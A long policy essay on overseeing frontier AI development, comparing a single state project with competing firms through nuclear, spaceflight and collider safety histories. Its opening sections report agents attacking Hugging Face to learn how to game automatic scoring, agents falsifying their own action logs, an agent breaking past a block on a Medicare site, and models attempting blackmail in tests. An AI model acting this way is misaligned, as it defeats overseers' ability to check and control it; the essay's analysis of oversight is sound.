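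Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe receiving more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning.

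They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI's own report did not give the number of attackers, but the company confirmed the figure, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

The investigators also explained the motive differently. OpenAI calls the agents' attempts to look up solutions a primary driver of the incident. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents could already produce the answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to make the automatic scoring accept answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's account describes this too but gives it less prominence. The difference matters because an agent that studies how its work is scored is learning to deceive whoever checks it, not just cheating on a test. The agents also looked for ways to falsify the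 records of their own actions, the kind of records that inspectors would depend on. About 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined contained successful falsifications, all of them small.

OpenAI controlled much of the investigation. It set the scope, which excluded the events of May and OpenAI's own response, so the investigators could not examine why the early warnings had failed. It could also remove non-public information from their report, although they state that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The investigators relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to read the transcripts. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that, even after both reports, the public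 had not seen the specific instructions OpenAI gave the agents under investigation.

Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. This affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their conclusions. An inspector with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

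### The delay over Medicare

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched its records for other misbehaviour. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the search found an agent had broken into a statistics website run by Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was researching medical spending and, when refused some information, found a way around the block. It reached non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records.

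The intrusion took place on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI had documented it internally by 12 August but did not notify the agency that runs Medicare until 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. It sent the notice to an email address meant for security tips from the public. OpenAI attributed the delay after August to "validating and investigating the facts", while the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the company had taken "way too long", ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported. Within the government, the email took nine days to reach his office and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

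In this case the developer was better placed than the victim to find the intrusion, because it could search the records of billions of agent runs. But it also decided when to tell the victim. A single project would have the same advantage and would also decide when to tell victims. Its member governments could demand prompt notice of anything that affected them, but a country outside the project might wait as long as Australia did.

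### When two companies tested each other's models

Developers can also look for faults in each other's systems before anything goes wrong. In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own tests for signs of misalignment on the other's public models. Both companies relaxed some safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, and they published the results that August.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as its own models or better overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse, including requests about drugs and biological weapons. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, and models from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail their operators in artificial scenarios that gave them a strong reason to. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models were good at following a developer's rules when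 a user tried to override them, but some attempts to trick them into breaking their safety rules worked better than on o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to tempt a model into inventing facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the time, which reduced false statements but made the models less useful.

An independent evaluator could have run many of these tests. But a competing developer also has staff who train frontier models, tests that the other company did not train its models to pass, and models of its own for comparison. Anthropic could not have learned from an internal audit that a rival's models did better on Anthropic's own tests.

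The exercise covered only models already available to the public. Neither company examined the other's training or unreleased prototypes, and an unreleased prototype led the attack on Hugging Face. The arrangement also depended on goodwill. In August 2025, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, although Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety evaluations.

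Teams within a single project could test each other's models at any stage of training, but they could not compare them with an independent developer's models. Competing developers can gain from exposing faults in each other's models, but they also have a reason to test leniently, since each knows its own models will be tested next.

### How much companies let outsiders ask

METR had a harder time when it prepared a public report on the risk of losing control of AI at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. A METR researcher writes in Planned Obsolescence that the evaluators had to justify in advance how each question related to misalignment. They could not ask a company to describe its training in detail, but they could ask whether its models reasoned in a form that people cannot read. All four companies said they did not use such designs. A friend of the researcher compared this to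 checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

The companies' lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact anything. For months only a few people at METR could discuss all the evidence. When a wider group saw it, they raised many points that the first group had not considered. Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised some evaluators employee-level access, which would remove part of this problem at those two companies.

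### Total research transparency

Plan A would go much further, to what the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* calls "total research transparency". Nearly all research at frontier companies would be public, including their code, experiments and the written reasoning of the AI systems that help with the work. Anyone could buy computing time in the research data centres and have the same access as the companies' own researchers. A university group could, for example, watch a model's progress during training or test a half-trained version.

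Model weights and some of the training data would stay secret, and even the companies' researchers could not view them directly. The slow connection that protects the weights would carry about one megabyte per second, and the public would get a copy of everything that left. At that rate a thief would need about 32 years to copy a petabyte, but less than four months to copy ten terabytes, so the limit would protect a small model much less.

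The transparency plan compares this proposal with two more secretive ones and very roughly estimates how many algorithmic advances would leak under each.

| Arrangement | Who sees the research | Share of advances that leak |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Almost anyone | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and government auditors inside a secure area, who publish edited reports | 47% |
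| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who may not leave or send information out | 14% |

Nearly half of the advances would leak even under filtered transparency, because researchers could memorise ideas and take them home. The planners conclude that openness has smaller drawbacks than it appears to, and that badly designed regulation is a greater danger than secret projects. Officials judging a safety case could hear from critics worldwide, including engineers at rival companies, instead of depending on the company that wrote it. Openness would also make it harder to give a model secret loyalties, and would reduce the incentive to develop powerful but dangerous methods, since any company that found one would have to share it immediately.

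That last effect might also discourage useful discoveries. A company that could not keep a new training method to itself would have less reason to pay for the research, even if the method made its models safer, so governments might have to fund such work. If Zollman's model applies, sharing every result with every researcher could also lead them all to abandon a good method after one discouraging experiment.

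The most serious objection is that published methods would help people who ignore the rules. Plan A's controls on chips would do little against a method that needed only modest hardware, and nobody could withdraw it once it was public. Some critics would restrict AI research the way governments restrict nuclear weapons research, with security clearances and penalties for disclosure. Defenders of openness reply that the American and Chinese governments would still know the dangerous method and could use it secretly, while the public would be less able to judge the risks. The planners also intend to slow the search for such methods, and *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that they are still substantially uncertain about covert projects.

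The transparency plan names two other drawbacks. Companies might avoid experiments that could make their models look bad, because they could not hide the results. Leading companies and much of the US executive branch would probably oppose the policy, because it would give away valuable secrets.

### Could a single project be as open?

A single project would not need to hide its methods from commercial rivals, so its governments could in principle require it to publish as much as Plan A would. Brundage thinks his collaboration should keep its weights secret but not its work in general, because secrecy would deprive it of useful criticism and make other countries suspect it of trying to race ahead.

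But a monopoly would have a stronger security reason to keep its algorithms secret. It would rely on its lead to protect the world from a breakout, and each method it published would reduce that lead. Under Plan A, a covert project that copied a published method would face many companies that already had it. MAGIC's design calls for secrecy. An open monopoly seems possible, but it would have to rely on chip controls about as much as Plan A does.

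The project would also need outsiders who could understand what it published. Under Plan A, engineers at dozens of companies would have the skill to notice a dangerous shortcut in a competitor's training records and a commercial reason to report it. A single project would have hired many of those engineers. Universities and independent institutes could do some of this checking if governments paid them and gave them computing time at the project. But few of their researchers would have trained a frontier model, and many might hope to work for the project.

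## How safely have large state and international projects been run?

Governments have run dangerous projects without commercial competitors, and several went badly wrong after people inside had noticed the fault. This record is relevant to AI because people who favour a single project expect its staff to be careful if no competitor could overtake them.

An organisation's safety culture is the shared habits that determine whether it puts safety ahead of schedule and cost. Advisers to the IAEA introduced the term in 1986 in their first report on the Chernobyl disaster, and defined it in *Safety Culture* (1991). They wanted safety to override production targets and schedules where necessary, and they wanted large organisations to have an independent internal unit that scrutinised safety and reported to senior managers. They warned that good procedures were not enough if people followed them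 mechanically. They expected most organisations to reply that they already did all this, so they added a list of questions for managers to ask themselves.

### Chernobyl

The Soviet state designed, built, ran and regulated the Chernobyl power station in Ukraine. Reactor 4 exploded there during a test on 26 April 1986. Two features of its design made it unstable. When its cooling water boiled into steam, the chain reaction could speed up and boil more water. The rods meant to stop the reaction also had graphite sections at their ends. If operators inserted a fully withdrawn rod, the graphite pushed water out of the lower core and briefly strengthened the reaction there, so an emergency shutdown could begin by increasing the power.

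Soviet engineers had discovered the fault in the rods at a Lithuanian plant, Ignalina, in 1983. According to *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a revised report by the IAEA's advisers often called INSAG-7, the chief design engineer told the other plants about the fault and promised to correct it, but made no changes. Many people apparently thought the dangerous conditions would never arise. An accident at a Leningrad reactor in 1975 had exposed related weaknesses, but the staff at Chernobyl did not know what had happened there or why.

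The regulator approved the reactors even though they fell short of many Soviet design rules, because it was not independent and could not resist pressure to produce power. On the night of the accident, the operators could have stopped when they failed to reach the planned power of 700 megawatts. Instead, they changed the test procedure on the spot and began at 200, with nearly all the control rods withdrawn. They did not know that having so few rods in the core made the reactor less stable. The computer that calculated the margin of rods in the core was about 50 metres from the controls and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure.

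Secrecy also distorted the investigation. At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, Soviet experts blamed the operators and did not mention the faulty rods. The IAEA's advisers found this plausible and repeated it. Some Western analysts could not reproduce the published power surge using the Soviet explanation, so they looked for another cause and proposed the rods. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect in 1987. In 1992 the IAEA withdrew several charges against the operators, including one that they had broken a rule against running below 700 megawatts. No such rule had existed. The IAEA still judged some of the operators' decisions very poor.

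The international body had experts but depended on the Soviet government for the facts. Inspectors of a foreign AI developer could be misled in the same way, and so could governments overseeing a single project if they relied on what its managers told them.

### Hanford

Hanford, in Washington state, made plutonium for American bombs. Its early record somewhat supports the idea that people take more care once a race ends. According to ACHRE, a 1990s presidential committee that investigated American radiation experiments, Hanford released nearly 685,000 curies of radioactive iodine between 1944 and 1947. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency, took over the site in 1947, and its advisers concluded that wartime risks were no longer justified. By 1949 the site's daily emissions had fallen to about a thousandth of their wartime peak. The site became much safer under the same state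 monopoly, although part of the improvement came from better filters and a better understanding of the hazard.

After the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, the US Air Force wanted to practise detecting Soviet plutonium plants by the gases they gave off. Hanford's emissions were by then too low for this, and instruments on a test flight could not detect them more than two miles away. In October 1949 the Air Force, the AEC and General Electric, the contractor that ran the site, agreed to release more on purpose.

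They carried out this "Green Run" on 3 December. Workers processed fuel that had cooled for 16 days, instead of the usual 90 to 100, and switched off the equipment that normally removed most of the iodine. About 8,000 curies of iodine escaped. The plan required weather that would keep the gas off the ground and carry it away, but the gas hung over the local area for several days. Contamination on some vegetation reached 400 times the level that scientists then thought would injure livestock if it were permanent.

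Hanford's staff knew that radioactive iodine was their most immediate hazard. Jack Healy, who worked in the site's radiation safety division, decided to go ahead with the release even though the weather was not as planned. He later recalled no pressure from the Air Force, but another Hanford scientist, quoted by Gizmodo, claimed that the staff had not wanted the release in that weather. Either way, the safety staff took part in an experiment they might have stopped. The site's manager considered the risk negligible, but wrote afterwards that they would resist doing it again.

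The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) judged that the 1949 release of radioactive iodine had quite limited effects on public health, and thought it fortunate that the risks had not been higher. Nobody knew at the time that people absorb most of this iodine through milk from cows that graze on contaminated grass. People living nearby could not object or take precautions because the government kept the release secret until 1986.

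Some of the secrecy had a military purpose, since the Soviet Union might have hidden its emissions if it had known how the Americans planned to detect them. But an organisation that is allowed to keep secrets for security will be tempted to hide its mistakes as well. Hanford's managers had hidden other risks too. In 1946 they sent a biologist to local farms disguised as a Department of Agriculture official, so that he could measure iodine in animals without telling their owners why. Goodman, who studied the deliberate releases for the committee, writes that the AEC's insurance branch formally took part in deciding what to declassify, to protect the agency from lawsuits.

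### Challenger and Columbia

NASA's space shuttle was a largely civilian programme, and the public watched its launches on television. Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, shortly after take-off, and its crew of seven died. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas had escaped through it.

NASA had known since 1982 that a failure of this joint could destroy the shuttle. The O-rings in these joints were damaged or leaked gas on only one of the first nine flights, but on more than half of the next sixteen. After an especially bad case in a related joint in 1985, NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches. The manager of the booster project waived it for six flights in a row, and the programme's most senior managers did not know it existed.

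On the evening before Challenger's launch, engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned that cold could stiffen the O-rings. They recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. The forecast was 26°F (−3°C). The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident heard that a NASA official said he was "appalled" by this advice but would not launch against it. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately. One told its head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and they reversed the recommendation. The engineering head later testified that he had felt obliged to prove that the booster would fail, when normally Thiokol had to prove that it was ready, so NASA had in effect made launching the default.

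Thiokol could have prevented the launch by keeping to its advice. The commission concluded that the company gave way to please a major customer. MacAskill's AI project would have a similar relationship with the companies it hired, since, as an international monopoly, it would be their only possible customer for frontier work.

NASA's senior managers could have stopped the launch too, but nobody told them about the engineers' objections. The launch director testified that he would not have launched if he had known. The Presidential Commission found that no one had thought to invite a safety representative to the discussion with Thiokol. The safety office at the centre responsible for the boosters reported to the director who oversaw their development. At headquarters, the chief engineer had two people working on shuttle safety and reliability, one spending a quarter of their time on it and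 the other a tenth.

The schedule came from NASA itself, which had advertised the shuttle as a routine and economical way into space and planned 24 flights a year by 1990. It managed nine in 1985, and the Presidential Commission doubted that it could have flown the 15 planned for 1986. The commission found no outside pressure on the decision to launch Challenger. But in a recommendation reprinted in NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations*, it blamed the country's reliance on the shuttle as its main launch system for "a relentless pressure" to fly more often. The lack of an alternative made the schedule worse, because military, scientific and commercial customers were all waiting for the same few vehicles. The shuttle did have some competition from Europe's Ariane rocket, which also launched commercial satellites.

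NASA reorganised after the inquiry, but seventeen years later it lost Columbia in a similar way. During the launch in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. Foam had come off the same part of the tank on at least six earlier flights, and one of those pieces had caused a significant strike a few months before. According to CAIB, the board that investigated the accident, managers kept flying partly to finish a section of the International Space Station on time.

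According to a NASA case study (2011), the engineers who reviewed the launch film had never seen such a large foam strike so late in the ascent, and no camera showed the damage clearly. NASA's engineers and managers made three requests for pictures of the wing in orbit, and the board counted at least eight missed opportunities to discover the damage (reprinted by Spaceflight Now). NASA never obtained the pictures, and managers went on believing that foam could not seriously harm the shuttle. Columbia broke up on its return, killing another crew of seven. The board thought a rescue might have been possible if NASA had recognised the damage early enough.

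The engineers' doubts got lost between NASA's layers of management without anyone having to classify them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who wrote much of the board's chapter comparing the two accidents, calls this "structural secrecy". OpenAI lost its early warnings about the agents' message board in much the same way, so the failure occurs in both companies and government agencies. In *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), Vaughan also warns that money and schedules were still straining NASA.

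### The collider and the fusion reactor

CERN, the laboratory that many AI proposals invoke, had a serious accident in 2008 at its Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which collides particles in a 27-kilometre tunnel. On 19 September, nine days after the machine's first run, an electrical connection between two magnets failed. Several tonnes of helium burst out and damaged dozens of magnets. Nobody was hurt because the tunnel was empty. As at Chernobyl, there had been a sign of trouble. Temperature readings from a test a few days earlier had shown unusual warmth near the connection, but the engineers recognised this only afterwards. They had also designed the pressure valves for a much smaller leak.

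CERN published an account of the accident's causes within a month. It repaired the machine, restarted it late in 2009, and ran it at about half its design energy for the next two years. It did not approach full energy until 2015, after engineers had reinforced the connections throughout the ring. This caution is hard to attribute to a lack of competition, because physicists at Fermilab near Chicago were also looking for the Higgs boson at the time. But CERN had just suffered an expensive accident, and another would have delayed it more than running at half energy did.

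Some people feared a much worse outcome, in which the collisions would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. CERN asked a group of physicists to review this possibility, and they reported in 2008 that there was no danger. Cosmic rays have been striking the Earth for billions of years, often with more energy than the LHC can produce. The physicists calculated that these natural collisions were already equivalent to about 100,000 LHC programmes.

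This argument had a gap, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray might fly through the Earth, while one made in the collider might be slow enough to stay. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano closed the gap by looking at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop the fast ones too. If such black holes were dangerous, these stars would not have survived as long as they have.

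Most of the reviewers worked for CERN, and a committee of outside scientists that advised CERN endorsed their findings. No independent regulator had to approve the argument about black holes. It was credible largely because it was published, so any physicist could check it for mistakes. The review would be a poor model for an AI project's safety case because it relied on evidence from natural cosmic-ray collisions, and there is no comparable natural evidence about superintelligence.

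The clearest example of an outside body stopping work comes from ITER, an experimental fusion reactor that China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States are building in southern France. Its founding agreement requires it to obey French nuclear safety law. In January 2022 France's nuclear regulator refused to let ITER start welding the steel chamber at its centre, which would have been very hard to undo. The regulator was not satisfied that the shielding would protect workers adequately from radiation or that the foundations could carry the weight. It also had questions about sections of the chamber that had arrived slightly misshapen.

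Later that year ITER announced that it had to repair the misshapen sections and replace cracked cooling pipes. Workers dismantled a part of the chamber that was already in place. The project has since postponed the start of its research from 2025 to 2034, partly because of these repairs, the pandemic and late deliveries.

ITER's seven members include rivals that disagree about much else, yet all of them accepted that one country's regulator could hold up a project costing many billions of euros. That is encouraging for an international AI project. Accepting that risk was probably easier because fusion research offers no quick military advantage and no member depended on ITER finishing first.

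### Airlines under outside investigation

Airlines and aircraft makers compete hard, yet flying has become very safe. In *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?* (2024), Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimate that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, compared with one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. The risk per boarding fell by a factor of about 39.

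Regulators can ground an aircraft, and investigators independent of the airline and the manufacturer examine crashes. Under international rules, the purpose of an investigation is to prevent another accident, not to assign blame. American pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially through a system that NASA has run for the aviation regulator since 1976. Better engines, radar and training also account for much of the improvement in safety. But aviation shows that an industry with many competitors can become very safe when outsiders have both information and power.

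The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when that arrangement weakens. Boeing developed the aircraft quickly to compete with a new Airbus, and the US regulator let Boeing employees do much of the certification work. A MAX crashed in October 2018. The regulator then estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if the flight-control software wasn't fixed, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. A second MAX crashed in March 2019, bringing the number of deaths to 346. China grounded the aircraft the next day and other countries followed, with the United States among the last. Having several regulators helped because one could act before the manufacturer's own government did.

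### What differed between the cases?

| Case | Competitors | Could outsiders examine the hazard beforehand? | Could an outside body stop the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford's 1949 release | None | No | No |
| Chernobyl | None | No | Not in practice |
| Space shuttle | Some, for satellites | Partly | No |
| LHC | One scientific rival | Yes | Partly, through the host states |
| ITER | Few | Yes | Yes |
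| Airlines | Many | Mostly | Yes |

The number of competitors does not predict which projects were careful. Public ownership did not guarantee caution, although Hanford's emissions fell after the war. Managers without competitors still had targets for electricity, flights or a space station module, and a government with a monopoly at home could still be racing a government abroad. An international AI project that included every capable state would end the foreign race, but it could still promise its members more than it could safely deliver.

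The last two columns fit the outcomes better, though six cases are too few to prove much. Hanford, Chernobyl and the shuttles are well known because they went wrong, and a list of little-known successes would look different. France's largely state-owned nuclear power stations have run for decades without a disaster like Chernobyl. The US Navy is military, secretive and the only owner of its ships. It has operated reactors at sea since the 1950s and reports that it has never had a reactor accident, so secrecy can evidently coexist with strict habits. Private ownership does not guarantee safety either, as the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 showed.

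The two international projects are an even smaller sample. If each had faced a one-in-five chance of disaster, the chance that both escaped it would still have been 64 per cent. ITER has not yet operated, so its record covers only construction. The death rates of airlines and shuttles also don't measure how careful their managers were, because spaceflight is inherently far more dangerous than air travel.

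The hazards were also much better understood than misalignment is. Investigators made flying safer by studying many crashes, but nobody could do the same after a lasting loss of human control of AI. The French regulator could calculate how much weight ITER's foundations would bear, whereas there is no such test for alignment yet. A regulator with the same authority over an AI project could still require answers to its questions before letting the project take a step that would be hard to reverse.

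NASA engineers had recovered scorched O-rings, and Soviet engineers had measured the fault in the control rods. In both cases managers persuaded themselves that this physical evidence did not matter much. Early signs of misalignment would probably be even easier to explain away.

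## Who checks a body that both builds and polices AI?

France's regulator could halt ITER because its success did not depend on the reactor. The MAGIC proposal has no equivalent regulator. Hausenloy and colleagues would let the project itself judge whether it had proved a model safe. They mention a monitoring agency and an auditing body as possible additions but don't explain what either could stop.

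The managers of such a project would have a conflict of interest, because governments would judge them by the systems they produced while relying on them to decide when a system was too dangerous to continue. Even honest managers could read ambiguous test results too hopefully. Companies have the same conflict, but a monopoly would have hired most of the people qualified to challenge it. MAGIC's scientists would also sign non-compete clauses barring them from similar work after they left, which might stop them from joining an inspectorate.

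The planners of 1946 saw an advantage in having one body both develop atomic energy and keep it safe. Governments later tried combining the two jobs.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

In 1954 Congress told the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to continue making nuclear weapons, encourage companies to build nuclear power stations, and protect the public from those stations. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation* (Walker, 2000) calls these functions "in many respects inseparable and incompatible".

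The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the AEC's safety work, describes an early example in its official history. In January 1956, a group of utilities applied to build an advanced reactor called a fast breeder within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's outside safety advisers reported that they had too little information to be sure it could run there without endangering the public. While the AEC was still reviewing the application, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional committee that he planned to attend the groundbreaking ceremony.

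The AEC refused to give the governor of Michigan the advisers' report and approved the reactor's construction by three votes to one. The utilities still had to resolve the safety questions before they could load fuel. Harold Vance, who voted in favour, admitted that the AEC would ordinarily have waited for better evidence, but said waiting "might delay a very important program". Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though without a dangerous release of radiation.

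A more serious dispute began over emergency cooling. By the late 1960s reactors were so large that a melting core might break through the building meant to contain it, so safety depended on getting water to the core in time. The AEC had planned an experimental reactor to test this, but diverted money from it to breeder reactors over the objections of its own regulatory staff. In small tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, about 90 per cent of the emergency water escaped through the simulated break without reaching the core.

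The model core was 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, so the tests proved little about real plants. But the AEC tried to keep the results from the public and withheld information from the congressional committee that supervised it. It also issued interim cooling rules before its own task force had finished studying the problem.

Public hearings on the rules began in January 1972. According to Ford and Kendall (1974), the hearing board consisted of AEC employees. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* (2019) quotes testimony from Daniel Ford, a critic of the rules, that he had been surprised to find many people at the AEC's laboratories closer to his view than to the official one. The AEC evidently employed people who understood the problem, but its leaders had reasons not to publicise these employees' doubts.

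By 1974, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that the agency promoting it should not also regulate it, as the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) did. Critics compared the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse, while President Nixon wanted faster licensing during an energy crisis. President Ford signed the law dividing the AEC that October (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The NRC and a separate research agency began work in January 1975.

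Larger cooling tests from 1978 on were more reassuring, so the AEC may have been right about the reactors. But it could not have known that in 1971, when it was hiding the evidence against them. Its conflict of interest was milder than a single AI project's would be, because private companies owned most of the power stations it licensed.

### Fukushima's regulator

Until 2012, Japan's main nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Officials moved between the agency and the rest of the ministry. In March 2011 a tsunami cut the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament appointed an independent inquiry under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, which in July 2012 called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO.

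The inquiry found that the regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of power. TEPCO had not prepared for this, and the regulators had not required it to. The inquiry also blamed the regulators' lack of expertise, which had left them dependent on the industry.

Moving the regulator out of the ministry might not have been enough. Japan also had a Nuclear Safety Commission outside the ministry. In the early 1990s the commission decided that operators did not need to prepare for a long power failure, then asked the operators to write the justification.

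The regulator that replaced both bodies in 2012 has a "no-return rule", which is meant to stop its officials from going back to ministries that promote nuclear power. In November 2024 it refused to let a reactor restart, its first such refusal, because it could not rule out an active fault underneath.

### The IAEA and the Convention on Nuclear Safety

The IAEA has a double mandate too. Its statute requires it to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, and to ensure as far as it can that its assistance serves no military purpose. An agency that promotes nuclear power might be reluctant to embarrass a country that uses it. Yet in March 2003 the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived Iraqi nuclear weapons programme, although the United States was then using that alleged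 programme to justify a war. An international AI developer would have a harder task because it would be reporting on itself, whereas the IAEA builds no power reactors, so its inspectors do not have to condemn their employer's own product.

The *Convention on Nuclear Safety*, adopted in 1994, requires each party to ensure "an effective separation" between its regulator and any organisation that promotes or uses nuclear energy. The regulator must also have adequate authority, competence, money and staff. The IAEA counted 95 parties in April 2024.

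The parties enforce the rule mainly by peer review. Each party reports on its own compliance, and the others question the report. The NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) is an example from the United States. Japan belonged to the convention throughout the years when its regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, so peer review can fail to enforce the rule.

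The rule would also need rewriting for an internationally owned project. The *Convention on Nuclear Safety* defines a regulator as a body that gets its legal authority from a member state. If the AI project's governing council set up the regulator instead, the project and its regulator would answer to the same people. The AEC tried this kind of separation in 1963, when it moved its regulatory staff to a different building but left the same commissioners in charge of both promotion and safety.

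### Immunity and appointments

International organisations usually have immunity from national courts, which prevents a host government from controlling them through its judges. This immunity can also leave people they harm without a remedy. In 2010 UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti, where the epidemic killed about 10,000 people. The UN rejected the victims' claims for compensation, and American courts dismissed their lawsuit because the UN was immune. The treaty that grants this immunity also requires the UN to provide another way of settling such claims, but the courts held that the UN was immune even if it did not.

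The founders of an organisation can limit its immunity, much as ITER's did by accepting French safety law. The founders of an AI project could let a court enforce its safety rules, but they would have to agree to this before the project became powerful enough to resist.

Member states also appoint and can remove the people in charge. In April 2002 the United States persuaded members of the organisation that enforces the chemical weapons ban to dismiss its head, José Bustani. The United States accused him of mismanagement, but he said it wanted him out because he was trying to bring Iraq into the treaty. In 2003, after he had been replaced, a tribunal for international civil servants ruled that the dismissal was unlawful and awarded him compensation.

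A legislature can abolish a national agency, as Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. An international project would answer only to its members, who would also be its investors and customers. The International Court of Justice could not hear a lawsuit against the project, because only states can be parties to its cases.

### Six possible checks

| Check | Who appoints it? | What can it see? | What can it stop? |
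|---|---|---|---|
| Separate inspectorate | Member states, preferably without the project's council | Everything, if the treaty grants entry | Training or deployment, if it issues licences |
| National regulator | The host government | Work at sites in that country | Work at those sites |
| Embedded evaluators | An outside institute | Unreleased models and daily work | Nothing directly |
| Whistleblowers | Nobody | Their own part of the project | Nothing directly |
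| Members' veto | Each government | Mostly what managers report | Decisions that require a vote |
| Court | Member states together | Evidence that the parties bring | Actions that break the treaty |

An inspectorate with licensing power would have the strongest formal position, because the project would need its approval before acting. Its weakness is that governments can replace its leaders. The American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC* reports that in May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to revise all its regulations, with final rules due within 18 months. In June he dismissed Commissioner Chris Hanson, the first time a president had removed a sitting member. A treaty could give inspectors long fixed terms and a guaranteed budget, but a country that provided most of the computing power could still threaten to leave.

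National regulators can already enforce their rules through courts and police. But an AI project could avoid a strict regulator by moving a training run to a data centre in another country, whereas ITER cannot move its reactor. MacAskill's plan would put half of the data centres in the United States, so the most important regulator would answer to the United States, the member with the most votes. A small neutral country would have less influence over the project and would probably have to borrow experts.

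Embedded evaluators, like those Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit, could notice a problem before anyone reported it to a regulator, but they would depend on someone else to act on it. METR can still study other companies if it loses access to one, whereas under a monopoly an evaluator who lost the project's goodwill would have no other frontier developer to examine. The treaty would therefore have to guarantee evaluators entry and let them report to every member without the project's permission.

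Whistleblowers may see what managers hide from all of these people, but they need somewhere safe to report it. In 2000 Kei Sugaoka, an inspector who had worked at Fukushima Daiichi, told Japanese regulators that TEPCO had concealed a cracked component. The New York Times reported in 2011 that the regulators had revealed his identity to TEPCO and asked the company to inspect its own reactors. International organisations have also punished people for disclosures. In 2015 the UN suspended Anders Kompass, who had given French authorities an internal report on sexual abuse of children by French and other soldiers in the Central African Republic. It later cleared him.

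California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, but an international body might be immune from it. MAGIC's secrecy agreements would make disclosure even riskier for staff unless the treaty named officials outside the project they could lawfully tell.

A government with a veto can stop a decision without proving that a system is dangerous, which is useful when the evidence is ambiguous. But the veto covers only matters that reach a vote, and ministers would rely heavily on what managers told them about those matters. A government might also withhold consent to get a larger share of the profits, or drop a genuine objection once it had been paid.

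Courts are better at enforcing procedure than at judging technical risk. In July 1971 an American appeals court ruled that the AEC had not properly applied a new environmental law when licensing nuclear power stations. The judges did not have to decide whether a particular reactor was safe. The AEC changed its policy instead of appealing. A court could similarly rule that an AI project had skipped a required evaluation or refused to admit an inspector.

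A court would probably be too slow to stop a training run in progress, unless it could issue emergency orders. It would also need judges, and governments could block their appointment. The World Trade Organization's appeals body has been unable to hear new cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked appointments to it.

### Safety features for a government project

Some checks can operate within the project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) sets out such checks for a project controlled by the US government, without arguing that such a project should exist.

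Any member of the technical staff who feared an imminent danger could halt a training run with the help of only one designated senior colleague. That colleague would avoid interacting with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. To limit the damage a saboteur could do, the employee would have to justify the halt within about an hour, and longer halts would need approval from increasingly senior people. Toyota's factories similarly let any worker on the line stop production.

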